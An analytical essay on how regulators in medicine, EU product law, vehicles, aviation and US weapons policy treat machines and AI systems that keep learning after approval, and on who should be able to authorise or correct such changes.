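Most devices with AI features don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most manufacturers were not using these plans between 2023 and 2025 and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

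The available numbers are rough. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, citing another consultancy, reports that 10.2% of new clearances had an authorised plan by 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* quotes a June 2026 Congressional Research Service brief that puts the total number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. Multiplying the two would overstate the number of devices with plans, because the percentage covers only recent clearances and the total includes decades of older devices.

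These figures do not show whether any authorised device learns on its own during use. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic changes is not evidence that a manufacturer has put such a device on the market.

The FDA seems to want more change control plans, and not only for AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* notes that the agency's 2026 priorities include final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general.

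### The AI Act and systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

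Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. A medical alarm could therefore adapt within documented limits without a new assessment, but the exception would not cover a change the provider had never described.

The FDA reviews every change control plan before authorising it. Under the EU's AI Act, an outside body sometimes does the assessment, but certain product laws let the manufacturer do it alone if it follows recognised technical standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that manufacturers may keep that option. A provider could therefore assess its own description of how its system will learn.

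Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. If a system continues to learn after deployment, its provider must design it to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back in this way, and must deal with any loops that remain. The care-home robot that stopped making its noon round was in such a loop, and occasional trial offers would be one way to comply.

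The omnibus left these three provisions unchanged but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product model already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new rules unless its design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that this includes further units of the same model, but not whether learned changes can count as a change of design. A manufacturer could argue that the learning procedure is the design and that new weights are only its results. If an authority accepted this, a device could keep learning for years without having to meet the new rules.

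### Self-evolving machinery

A care-home robot is also a machine, and the EU's main law for machines will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Cars, aircraft and weapons have their own rules. The Regulation also excludes many household appliances that other EU laws cover, so it probably would not apply to a robot vacuum cleaner.

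For six categories of product, an outside body must assess whether the product complies. These include, according to a European Parliament summary, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by detecting a person and stopping the robot. Deciding when to offer a drink normally isn't a safety function, so a robot could learn a poor drinks schedule without this category applying.

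The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, it means behaviour that continues to change after release. On a broad reading, it also includes a neural network frozen at release, because the network's behaviour evolved through training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term and argues that it covers much more than many engineers would assume. The broad reading would presumably bring the company more work, though it may still be correct.

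The difference matters most to a manufacturer that has deliberately frozen the safety part of its machine, such as a network that a robot uses to detect people. Only the broad reading puts this network in the category that needs outside assessment. In ordinary English, "self-evolving" suggests continuing change, which favours the narrow reading. The reference to machine learning gives the broad reading some support, since it describes how the behaviour arose and doesn't mention whether learning continues.

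Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's technical requirements, in Annex III, covers control systems. It allows a machine to learn but restricts what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy, the section adds three requirements. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, a limit that closely resembles a safety envelope. It must be able to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. Finally, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

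These rules seem compatible with the compromise for worn brakes, in which the robot may lower its own speed limit but never raise it. Slowing down usually makes the robot safer, so the ban on hazardous changes would not normally prevent the robot from lowering its limit. The robot could not restore the higher limit by itself if doing so might cause a collision.

The one-year record is less useful for slow changes. If a safety system becomes less cautious over three years, the data from its first two years may be gone when an investigator starts work. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software has to cover five years after each upload, but a gradual change in learned weights may not be logged as a new version. The record of safety decisions also need not include the refusals that taught the care-home robot to skip the noon drinks.

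### What the omnibus changed for machines

Before the omnibus, both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act were due to apply to AI in machinery. Manufacturers objected to two sets of rules for one product. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports intensive lobbying by Germany and companies including Siemens and ASML. Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally pushed for an exemption.

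The European Union responded by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the article on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. EUROGIP points out that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

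Article 43, which makes an exception for changes planned in advance, is not on the list, so a care-home robot will presumably fall under the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. Under that definition, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also call for additional protection, such as new guards that require alterations to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable.

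That definition leaves out many learned changes. A robot that learned to skip the noon drinks could harm a resident, but no guard or stabiliser would fix that. A new driving style that made the robot likely to tip over might meet the definition, unless the manufacturer had planned for it. The definition doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. If a sentence like "the robot will improve its movements through experience" were enough, the manufacturer could count almost any change in movement as planned.

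### Who must be able to correct the machine?

The European Union requires correction to be "possible at all times" so that the machine remains inherently safe. This is the most relevant requirement for a machine whose maker is gone, but the Regulation doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction or what form it must take.

The Regulation's extra requirement for self-evolving machines probably covers more kinds of correction than stopping the robot, including restricting it, pausing its learning or rolling back an unsafe change. A stopped robot is usually safe, but the Regulation already requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times. The extra requirement would therefore add very little if a stop button were enough to meet it.

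The Regulation elsewhere defines a machine's lifetime as the period from its sale until someone discards it. If "at all times" covers that whole period, the duty continues even after the manufacturer closes, but nobody can compel a dissolved company to provide a correction. The duty concerns how companies design and build control systems, so authorities can realistically enforce it only while there is a company to hold responsible.

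The duty will have little effect after the manufacturer disappears unless it has already provided a way to correct the machine. The care-home robot would need a local switch to pause learning, and stored versions that an authorised person can restore without the manufacturer's server.

Suppose the manufacturer instead routes every correction except the emergency stop through its own cloud service. The robot can be corrected when it is sold, but only the emergency stop remains once the service ends. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the design never met the requirement, because companies fail often enough for this to be foreseeable. The manufacturer could reply that the Regulation doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to prepare for their own closure. The Regulation doesn't apply until January 2027, so courts have not yet had to choose between these arguments.

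Another provision helps a little by requiring that a lost network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the lost connection must not prevent the machine from stopping or let its parameters change in an uncontrolled and potentially hazardous way. This protects people from sudden failures when the servers shut down, but it doesn't require the robot to keep doing its job well. Separate rules on support periods cover how long a manufacturer must supply updates.

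Local correction also creates a security risk, since a visitor who could load an old version might restore a fault that the manufacturer had fixed. The Regulation requires critical software to be protected against corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention. The manufacturer therefore has to ensure that only authorized people can make corrections, even when it is no longer there to check who they are.

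### Which changes suit advance approval?

Advance approval works best when a manufacturer can describe a change beforehand and measure its result before anyone relies on it. Adapting a robot's speech recogniser to a resident's weakening voice is a reasonable candidate. The manufacturer's plan could let the robot adjust only the recogniser, require the new version to classify at least 98% of a set of her recorded answers correctly, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse.

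A plan for open-ended learning is much harder to write. Suppose it allows the robot to "learn new routines that help residents". Nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance, because nobody knows which routines the robot will learn. A test for opening cupboards doesn't show whether the robot can safely help someone out of a chair. The regulator could approve such a plan only by trusting the robot, or its manufacturer, to recognise a safe routine later.

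The Machinery Regulation partly avoids this difficulty by setting a boundary within which the machine is free to learn. This suits open-ended learning better, but gives less assurance that the machine still works well. The FDA's approach could detect that an alarm had become less accurate, provided the protocol tested for accuracy. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that had stopped offering water could still be within its permitted task and movement space.

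Manufacturers have some reason to think that even a well-written plan is too strict. If a new disease made unstable patients harder to recognise, the approved alarm might catch only 85% of episodes, and retraining might raise that to 92%. The retrained version would be better but still below the 94% minimum, so the plan would not allow its release. Patients would have to rely on the worse version until the FDA had considered a new submission. A plan could include an exception for such cases, but a loose exception would allow the gradual decline that the minimum prevents.

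Use of change control plans may be low because they are too demanding, or because many manufacturers have no significant updates to make or prefer to wait until they know what an update will contain. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Others could object that the plans are too loose. The regulator approves the test, but the manufacturer runs it and usually gains from a pass. If the protocol leaves out a group of patients, every later version can repeat the omission without a new review. The objection is stronger where the AI Act allows self-assessment, because no independent expert has to check the original protocol.

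Reviewing each version separately would catch some of these mistakes, but it would also delay improvements and might lead manufacturers to make fewer of them. For devices that drift, the delay would harm some patients. The FDA's power to require performance standards and notification of failures is a sensible compromise while the manufacturer is still operating. If the manufacturer closes, a device with an automatic plan could keep learning with nobody left to notify the FDA when something goes wrong.

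## How do the rules for vehicles, aircraft and weapons treat learning after approval?

The rules for cars, aircraft and weapons rarely ban learning in the field outright. They are mostly written for products that change only when someone installs a new version, so a machine that changes itself has no obvious way to comply.

### Vehicles and the audited update

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of cars that match it. But a car that matches its approved type when sold can run different steering software two years later. The main rule on such changes is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the international forum on vehicle standards. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

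Before approving such a vehicle, the authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, which is its procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. For each update, the manufacturer must work out which vehicles can take it and whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update out. The software company itemis notes that these duties apply to updates made by cable in a workshop as well as over the air.

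The regulation also uses a version identifier, called an RXSWIN, for software that matters to an approval. In an example from UL Solutions, a testing company, the identifier for steering software begins with "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation No. 79, and continues with the manufacturer's version number. An inspector can use it to find out which version the car should be running. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records an unresolved question about which identifiers a manufacturer must assign when it updates cars that are already registered.

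Installing the update must also be safe. The car needs enough power to finish the installation, the manufacturer must tell the user what will change, and the car must be able to recover if the installation fails or stops halfway. UL Solutions describes this recovery as a return to the previous state. This rollback covers only failed or interrupted installations, so the owner cannot use it to undo an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late.

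ISO 24089, an international standard for software updates in road vehicles, describes how to organise them, from checking a package to running an update campaign across a fleet. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* identifies it as the closest standard to Regulation No. 156. Following it should help a company prepare for the audit, but doesn't replace the approval.

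A car that learns on its own fits badly into this system. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own weights receives no package, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation doesn't apply. An authority could reply that the manufacturer must know which software each identifier refers to, and can't know this once 10,000 cars have each learned something different. The authority seems to have the better case, because otherwise an inspector could learn very little from the identifier. Qin and colleagues see the same weakness in signed updates, since a signature covers only what the manufacturer sent.

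Cars already learn a little in the field. For decades, engine controllers have stored small corrections to the fuel mixture as injectors clog and sensors age. Hardly anyone objects, because this learning changes a few numbers within fixed bounds and a mechanic can read and reset them. A neural network that decides when to brake has none of these advantages.

### Driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, in two texts. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation No. 185, works through type approval. The other, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

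Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes an approach built around a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties under the global technical regulation. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document the safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release. The list does not include learning in use.

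A manufacturer that wanted its cars to learn on the road would presumably have to show in its safety case that nothing a car might learn could make the risk unreasonable. That would be very hard. It is much easier to collect data from the fleet, retrain the software at headquarters and release a version that engineers have tested. The software still learns from the fleet's driving, but it does not change between releases.

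The UN group could still take up the question. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working party above it wants to extend its mandate by three years for further work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, also treats the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology works.

National law can make a company responsible for a car's behaviour. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard for self-driving. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing. Its duty covers how the car drives, whatever the cause, so it could hardly excuse a dangerous habit by saying that the car had learned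 it by itself. The financial requirement makes the company less likely to fail, but does not keep the car safe if the company does fail.

China pays more attention to individual updates. A February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry, and to get approval before changing approved technical parameters or automated driving functions. Manufacturers may not use an update to conceal a defect. A car that retrained itself every night could hardly comply, since the manufacturer would have nothing to file until after the change. China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation on automated driving builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

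### Aircraft: learned AI before learning AI

Aviation regulators distinguish most clearly between AI that stops learning before it enters service and AI that keeps learning in operation. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the terms offline and online learning, and its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only the offline kind. A network that spots runways could therefore be trained on millions of images before installation, but the copy in the cockpit would not keep learning.

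This is because the authorities approve the aircraft's design. US rules call a design change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A company needs the regulator's approval for a major change before the modified aircraft goes into service. If a flight control network changed itself during a flight, the aircraft might land with a design that nobody had approved.

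Both regulators also have a practical reason to begin with fixed AI. Engineers certify conventional flight software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing it. They can't trace a neural network's weights this way, and it makes sense to solve that problem for fixed networks before attempting it for networks that change.

The required level of safety makes learning after approval harder to allow. For airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly that long. Flight experience alone can't show that a design meets the target, so confidence has to come largely from understanding the design, and anything the system learned after approval would change what the engineers had understood.

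Starting with fixed AI sets the order of work and does not necessarily ban learning after deployment permanently. In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 research aircraft whose neural network adjusted the controls in response to simulated damage. Such a system could help a pilot who has lost part of a wing and cannot wait for a software update. But the X-15 shows how badly even a hand-written adaptive rule can respond in an emergency.

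### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The US military approves its own weapons. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the update deadline in early September 2026.

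The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some uses are exempt, including operator-supervised defence of bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. The Patriot system had a similar role in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

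The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn after release. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. For example, a drone approved to hunt armoured vehicles in open country may still be covered if it learns to recognise the same vehicles under snow, but it needs a new review if it starts treating pickup trucks as targets. That review depends on someone noticing the change, and the only record of it may be on board the drone.

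After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change, even a small one, must go through appropriate checks to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states. The drone's states might be searching, tracking and attacking. If the drone can now go from searching straight to attacking, the whole system may need testing again. If its network only begins to classify more shapes as tanks, the states and the transitions between them stay the same, so testers would have to find the change through the more general tests.

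All this assumes that testers learn of a change before the weapon is used in combat. A drone that learned and attacked on the same flight would leave no time for a test. On a strict reading, the directive therefore allows hardly any field learning that could affect safety. A developer could reply, as a manufacturer might under the AI Act, that the approval covered the learning procedure itself. The directive doesn't clearly settle this, but its requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology counts against this argument. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, links that requirement to the rise of deep learning, which produces systems that are hard to explain even if they don't keep learning in the field.

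The directive is unusually explicit about correction. Before fielding, officials must verify that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in operation. Operators need clear procedures for deactivating its functions. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The weapon can end an engagement without a communications link, but reprogramming it requires one, and enemies routinely jam such links in war.

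Practice may be looser than the text. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Monitoring after release should reveal changes in a weapon or its surroundings, but it is also uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

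The rules also leave a gap for software that chooses targets but does not fire at them. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so if the Pentagon classes targeting software as something else, the software could learn to rank different people or vehicles first without triggering a weapon review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

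Another Pentagon instruction is stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, the instruction has required human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The Pentagon wrote the instruction for software teams, but a weapon that wrote its own skills as program code, as the robots in the ASPIRE experiments did, would produce changes of this kind.

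### The international debate

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. In a 2018 paper, China proposed five defining features of these weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that the machine learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another was that nobody can stop the machine once it has started. The definition required all five features, so it would have excluded a learning weapon with a working off switch.

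In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would cover many more learning weapons than China's definition, which requires that the weapon be impossible to stop. The ban would apply if the officer launching the weapon had to judge its effects from tests of an earlier version. A weapon that learned only how to hold its course in a crosswind might still be acceptable, since its effect on the target would stay predictable.

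Other positions leave more room for interpretation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government could read either phrase as forbidding a weapon to change its own targeting, or as permitting it after careful tests. The Cove also reports that 42 states jointly declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text from the Geneva talks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states want regulation or a ban.

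### Do speed, stopping and the link explain the differences?

| | What the authority approves | What counts as a change | Who must know | Learning between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (UN rules) | The vehicle type and the company's update procedures | An update that affects an approved system | The authority, and the user for each update | Small bounded adjustments are common, but Regulation No. 156 has no clear route for more |
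| Aircraft | The design | Anything with an appreciable effect on airworthiness is a major change | The regulator, before the change enters service | The 2024 European guidance covers only AI that stays fixed |
| US weapons | A weapon for given missions, targets and surroundings | A substantial difference needs new senior review, and smaller changes need tests | Senior officials, testers and operators | No express ban, but little room without a waiver |

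How quickly mistakes do harm doesn't explain the differences in the table, because a car, an aircraft and a weapon can each kill within a second or two. It may help explain why the rules are looser in medicine, where the FDA will consider automatic changes under a change control plan and a nurse may have minutes to make up for a missed alarm.

The ability to stop explains the differences a little better. An airliner has to keep flying until it can land, and aviation regulators are the strictest about learning after approval. A driverless car can usually pull over, and a weapon can often hold its fire, at least before launch. But this explanation implies that cars should have much more freedom to learn than aircraft, and UN Regulation No. 156 gives them no clear way to learn after approval.

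A poor connection strengthens both the case for letting a machine learn in the field and the case against it. Most cars park within reach of a network every night, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* stresses how much the new UN rules depend on connections for monitoring and updates. Mechanics see airliners constantly. Cars and airliners can therefore get new behaviour from their makers, so they have little need to learn alone. A drone behind enemy jamming has the most to gain from learning by itself, but nobody can correct it if it learns the wrong thing.

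Who approves the machine probably explains more. A civil regulator is separate from the manufacturer, and the public will blame it much more readily for a crash than for an improvement that came a year late. The Pentagon both approves weapons and fights with them, so delays affect it directly. That would explain why it can waive its own senior reviews when the need is urgent. This reading is only plausible, since three industries are too few to separate the explanations.

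### Are fixed releases too slow?

War offers the strongest argument that they are, because the enemy changes its behaviour on purpose. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth draws the lesson from Ukraine that the military needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". As a rough illustration, suppose the enemy changes its jamming every $c$ days, and a tested release that deals with each change takes $r$ days to arrive. The weapon then fits its surroundings for a fraction

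$$1 - \frac{r}{c} \qquad (r \le c)$$

of the time. With a change every 30 days, a release that takes ten days keeps the weapon up to date for two-thirds of the time, and one that takes 25 days for only a sixth. If releases take 30 days or more, each one arrives too late to be of use. A drone that could adapt by itself within a day would be up to date for about 97% of the time.

During the rest of the time, people may die because an air defence system no longer recognises what is coming at them. A frozen weapon can also become more dangerous to civilians when its surroundings change. The Pentagon has begun to count delay as a danger in itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of September 2026 on defences against drones. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, sets a target of ten days for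 legal reviews, and forbids repeat safety reviews for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. (The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

But these measures speed up approval by people. In the example, cutting the release time from 25 days to five would keep a frozen weapon up to date five-sixths of the time, and engineers could still test every version. Field learning has an advantage over quick releases only if conditions change during a single mission, the link is down, or each machine needs different behaviour.

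The strongest argument for fixed releases in war is that the enemy can choose what a learning weapon experiences, whereas misleading experience in a hospital or care home usually arises by accident. If the enemy worked out how a drone learned, it could send out cheap decoys until the drone stopped attacking real tanks. It could also drive its tanks among ambulances until the drone associated tanks with ambulances. The enemy can also fool a weapon with fixed software, but the trick doesn't change the weapon's later behaviour, and engineers can study it before they release an update.

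The best argument for freezing a car's driving system after approval is that identical cars can pool their evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that a system causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, a regulator needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If 10,000 identical cars each drive 1,000 miles a month, they cover that distance in 30 months. If each car has learned something different, their miles no longer count as evidence about one system, and a single car would need 25,000 years to cover the distance. Most versions stay in use for less than 30 months, so regulators have to rely on simulations and near misses even for frozen cars.

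Cars and airliners can therefore get most of the benefit of adaptation from quicker releases, so there is little reason to give up tests of each version. The choice is harder for a weapon out of contact, and may depend on what the weapon learns. Learning which radio frequencies the enemy has jammed resembles an engine's fuel correction, because engineers can list the options in advance and reset the choice afterwards. Learning what counts as a target has no such bounds, and a mistake may kill someone before anybody can review it.

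## Who should be able to authorise a change?

Suppose the care-home robot has taught itself to help people out of armchairs and has practised on a weighted dummy. It now needs permission to try with a resident. The manufacturer, the home, a regulator, an independent assessor or the robot itself could make the final decision, and none of them is an obviously good choice.

### Five candidates

The manufacturer knows the robot best. It has the training data, the test equipment and the reports from other homes, so it can check whether the same movement has hurt anyone elsewhere, but it doesn't know that this resident has a weak left hip. A manufacturer that cares about its reputation will hesitate over a risky skill, but new skills also sell robots, and supporting old models costs money. If a defective robot injures someone, the victim can usually claim compensation from the manufacturer under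 product liability law. If the manufacturer approves a bad change, the mistake can reach every robot of that model.

Qin and colleagues give the key that widens a machine's boundary to the operator, which here is the care home. The home knows the resident, the chair and how many carers are on duty at night. It also owes its residents a duty of care, so it may have to pay compensation if it lets an unsuitable robot lift them. But it saves a salary if the robot replaces the second carer on the night shift, which could make it too ready to agree. It also can't run thousands of trials, so its manager would probably rely on the maker's summary. The resident bears most of the risk, so she, or whoever speaks for her, should at least be able to refuse to be lifted, even if others have authorised it.

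A regulator sees accident reports from competing manufacturers and earns nothing from sales. It tends towards caution, since the public blames it more for accidents than for delays. In many countries, victims find it hard to sue a regulator over a bad approval. Its main limitation is capacity. If 10,000 robots of one model each needed one new permission a year, and each request took a reviewer a day, the regulator would need about 45 full-time reviewers for that model alone. Regulators therefore mostly approve types of machine and procedures for changing them.

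An independent assessor sells no robots and can test those from several makers by the same method. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for governing robots, would have an accredited assessor test the whole robot, an AI laboratory test the underlying model, and the site operator authorise each task. But the manufacturer often pays the assessor and can choose a more lenient one next time.

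Assessors can also check the wrong thing. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid it from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which was auditing PIP's quality system. The company collapsed in 2010, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. An assessor who audited a robot's update procedure without testing what the robot had learned could similarly miss a dangerous skill.

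The robot has the most recent data about the chair and the floor. But learning can distort the judgement the robot would use to approve that learning, and a robot can't pay damages. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that software agents don't face the career, legal and reputational pressures that restrain employees with similar powers. It is therefore reasonable for the robot to approve its own changes only within bounds that somebody else has set. Within those bounds, it might choose to approach the chair more slowly.

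No candidate has all the knowledge needed, so it makes sense to divide the work. The manufacturer could test the lifting skill, an assessor could check the tests, and the home could decide whether to use it with this resident. Dividing the work delays changes, however, and each added party may be unavailable when needed.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns in use, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. On this account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she has control, meaning she knows the relevant facts and can choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if she uses the machine as described, but the manufacturer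 is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.

A manual cannot describe what a learning machine will do next month. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did not choose it. It was not necessarily a design flaw either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where traditional ideas of responsibility cannot settle who is answerable.

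One reply is that somebody chose to let the lift learn. Matthias partly accepts this, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. But he treats that as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. For the care-home robot there usually is a safe alternative, such as a version whose new skills stay switched off until someone approves them. A person who switches on unsupervised learning can foresee that there will be mistakes of that kind, though not the particular mistake.

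The law can also require compensation without finding anyone at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This could include a care home that installs its own lifting skill. These rules help the victim only if the liable party still exists and can pay.

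*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) challenges the idea more directly, arguing that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duties to explain a decision, answer to the public and prevent harm. This distinction is useful here because a named authoriser can take on those duties even when it would be unfair to blame her for an unpredictable error.

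A signed release makes the gap smaller, since a person has approved a specific version and could have read its test results. With unsupervised field learning, nobody has approved the version that is running. But a signature can also make people seem to have more control than they do. A night nurse who taps "approve" on a screen she doesn't understand has hardly more control than the operator of the lift, yet she would be easy to blame.

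### Who may open the lock?

Software locks often stop owners from changing a machine themselves by rejecting programs or spare parts that the manufacturer hasn't approved. The right-to-repair movement wants owners and independent repairers to be able to get past these locks.

Supporters of a right to repair argue that a manufacturer with the only key can set the price of a repair, delay it or refuse it. A farmer whose harvester stops in August may lose the crop while waiting for an authorised dealer. The US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2021 that it had found scant evidence for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions. A 2018 FDA report found too little evidence to conclude that servicing medical devices was causing a widespread public health problem, and it considered independent servicers important to health care. Neither report covered robots that learn,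 so both are weak evidence about changes to learned behaviour.

Manufacturers reply that a badly repaired phone mainly inconveniences its owner, while a badly modified robot can injure someone who had no say. They also fear being blamed for other people's modifications, and warn that attackers could exploit any access given to repairers. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that gives owners and independent garages access to the data that cars transmit. The US road safety regulator told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, because attackers might use such access to send commands to the steering or brakes of many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a version that works only over short-range wireless, so an attacker would have to be near each car. Requiring physical proximity is a sensible principle for local control of robots too.

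US law allows repair more readily than improvement. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking a lock on copyrighted software, but the Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions. In October 2024, the Librarian renewed exemptions for repairing consumer devices, medical devices and vehicles, including tractors. For consumer and medical devices, repair means restoring them to their original specifications or to authorised changes in those specifications. For vehicles, the exemption also covers lawful modification. If the care-home robot counted as a consumer or medical device, a technician could presumably break the lock to restore the robot's released behaviour, but not to teach it to lift. The exemptions also don't legalise the sale of lock-breaking tools, so a home without its own programmer may gain little from them.

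Some US states go further by requiring manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals. Oregon's 2024 law also restricts using software to reject replacement parts, though it exempts medical devices. Since 31 July 2026, an EU directive on repair has stopped manufacturers from using software to obstruct the repair of listed consumer goods, such as washing machines and phones, unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. The original list doesn't include care robots, and a company that runs care homes doesn't count as a consumer.

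Owners have a good case for being able to diagnose a machine, restrict it and return it to behaviour that worked, but manufacturers have a better case for controlling changes that let a machine do something new to other people.

### Building authority into the machine

Engineers build the rule about who may change a machine into its software, using digital signatures. The authorising party uses a private key to compute a signature for one exact file. The machine checks that signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. If anyone alters even one number in the file, the check fails. In the simplest design, one key signs everything, so anyone who steals it can control every machine.

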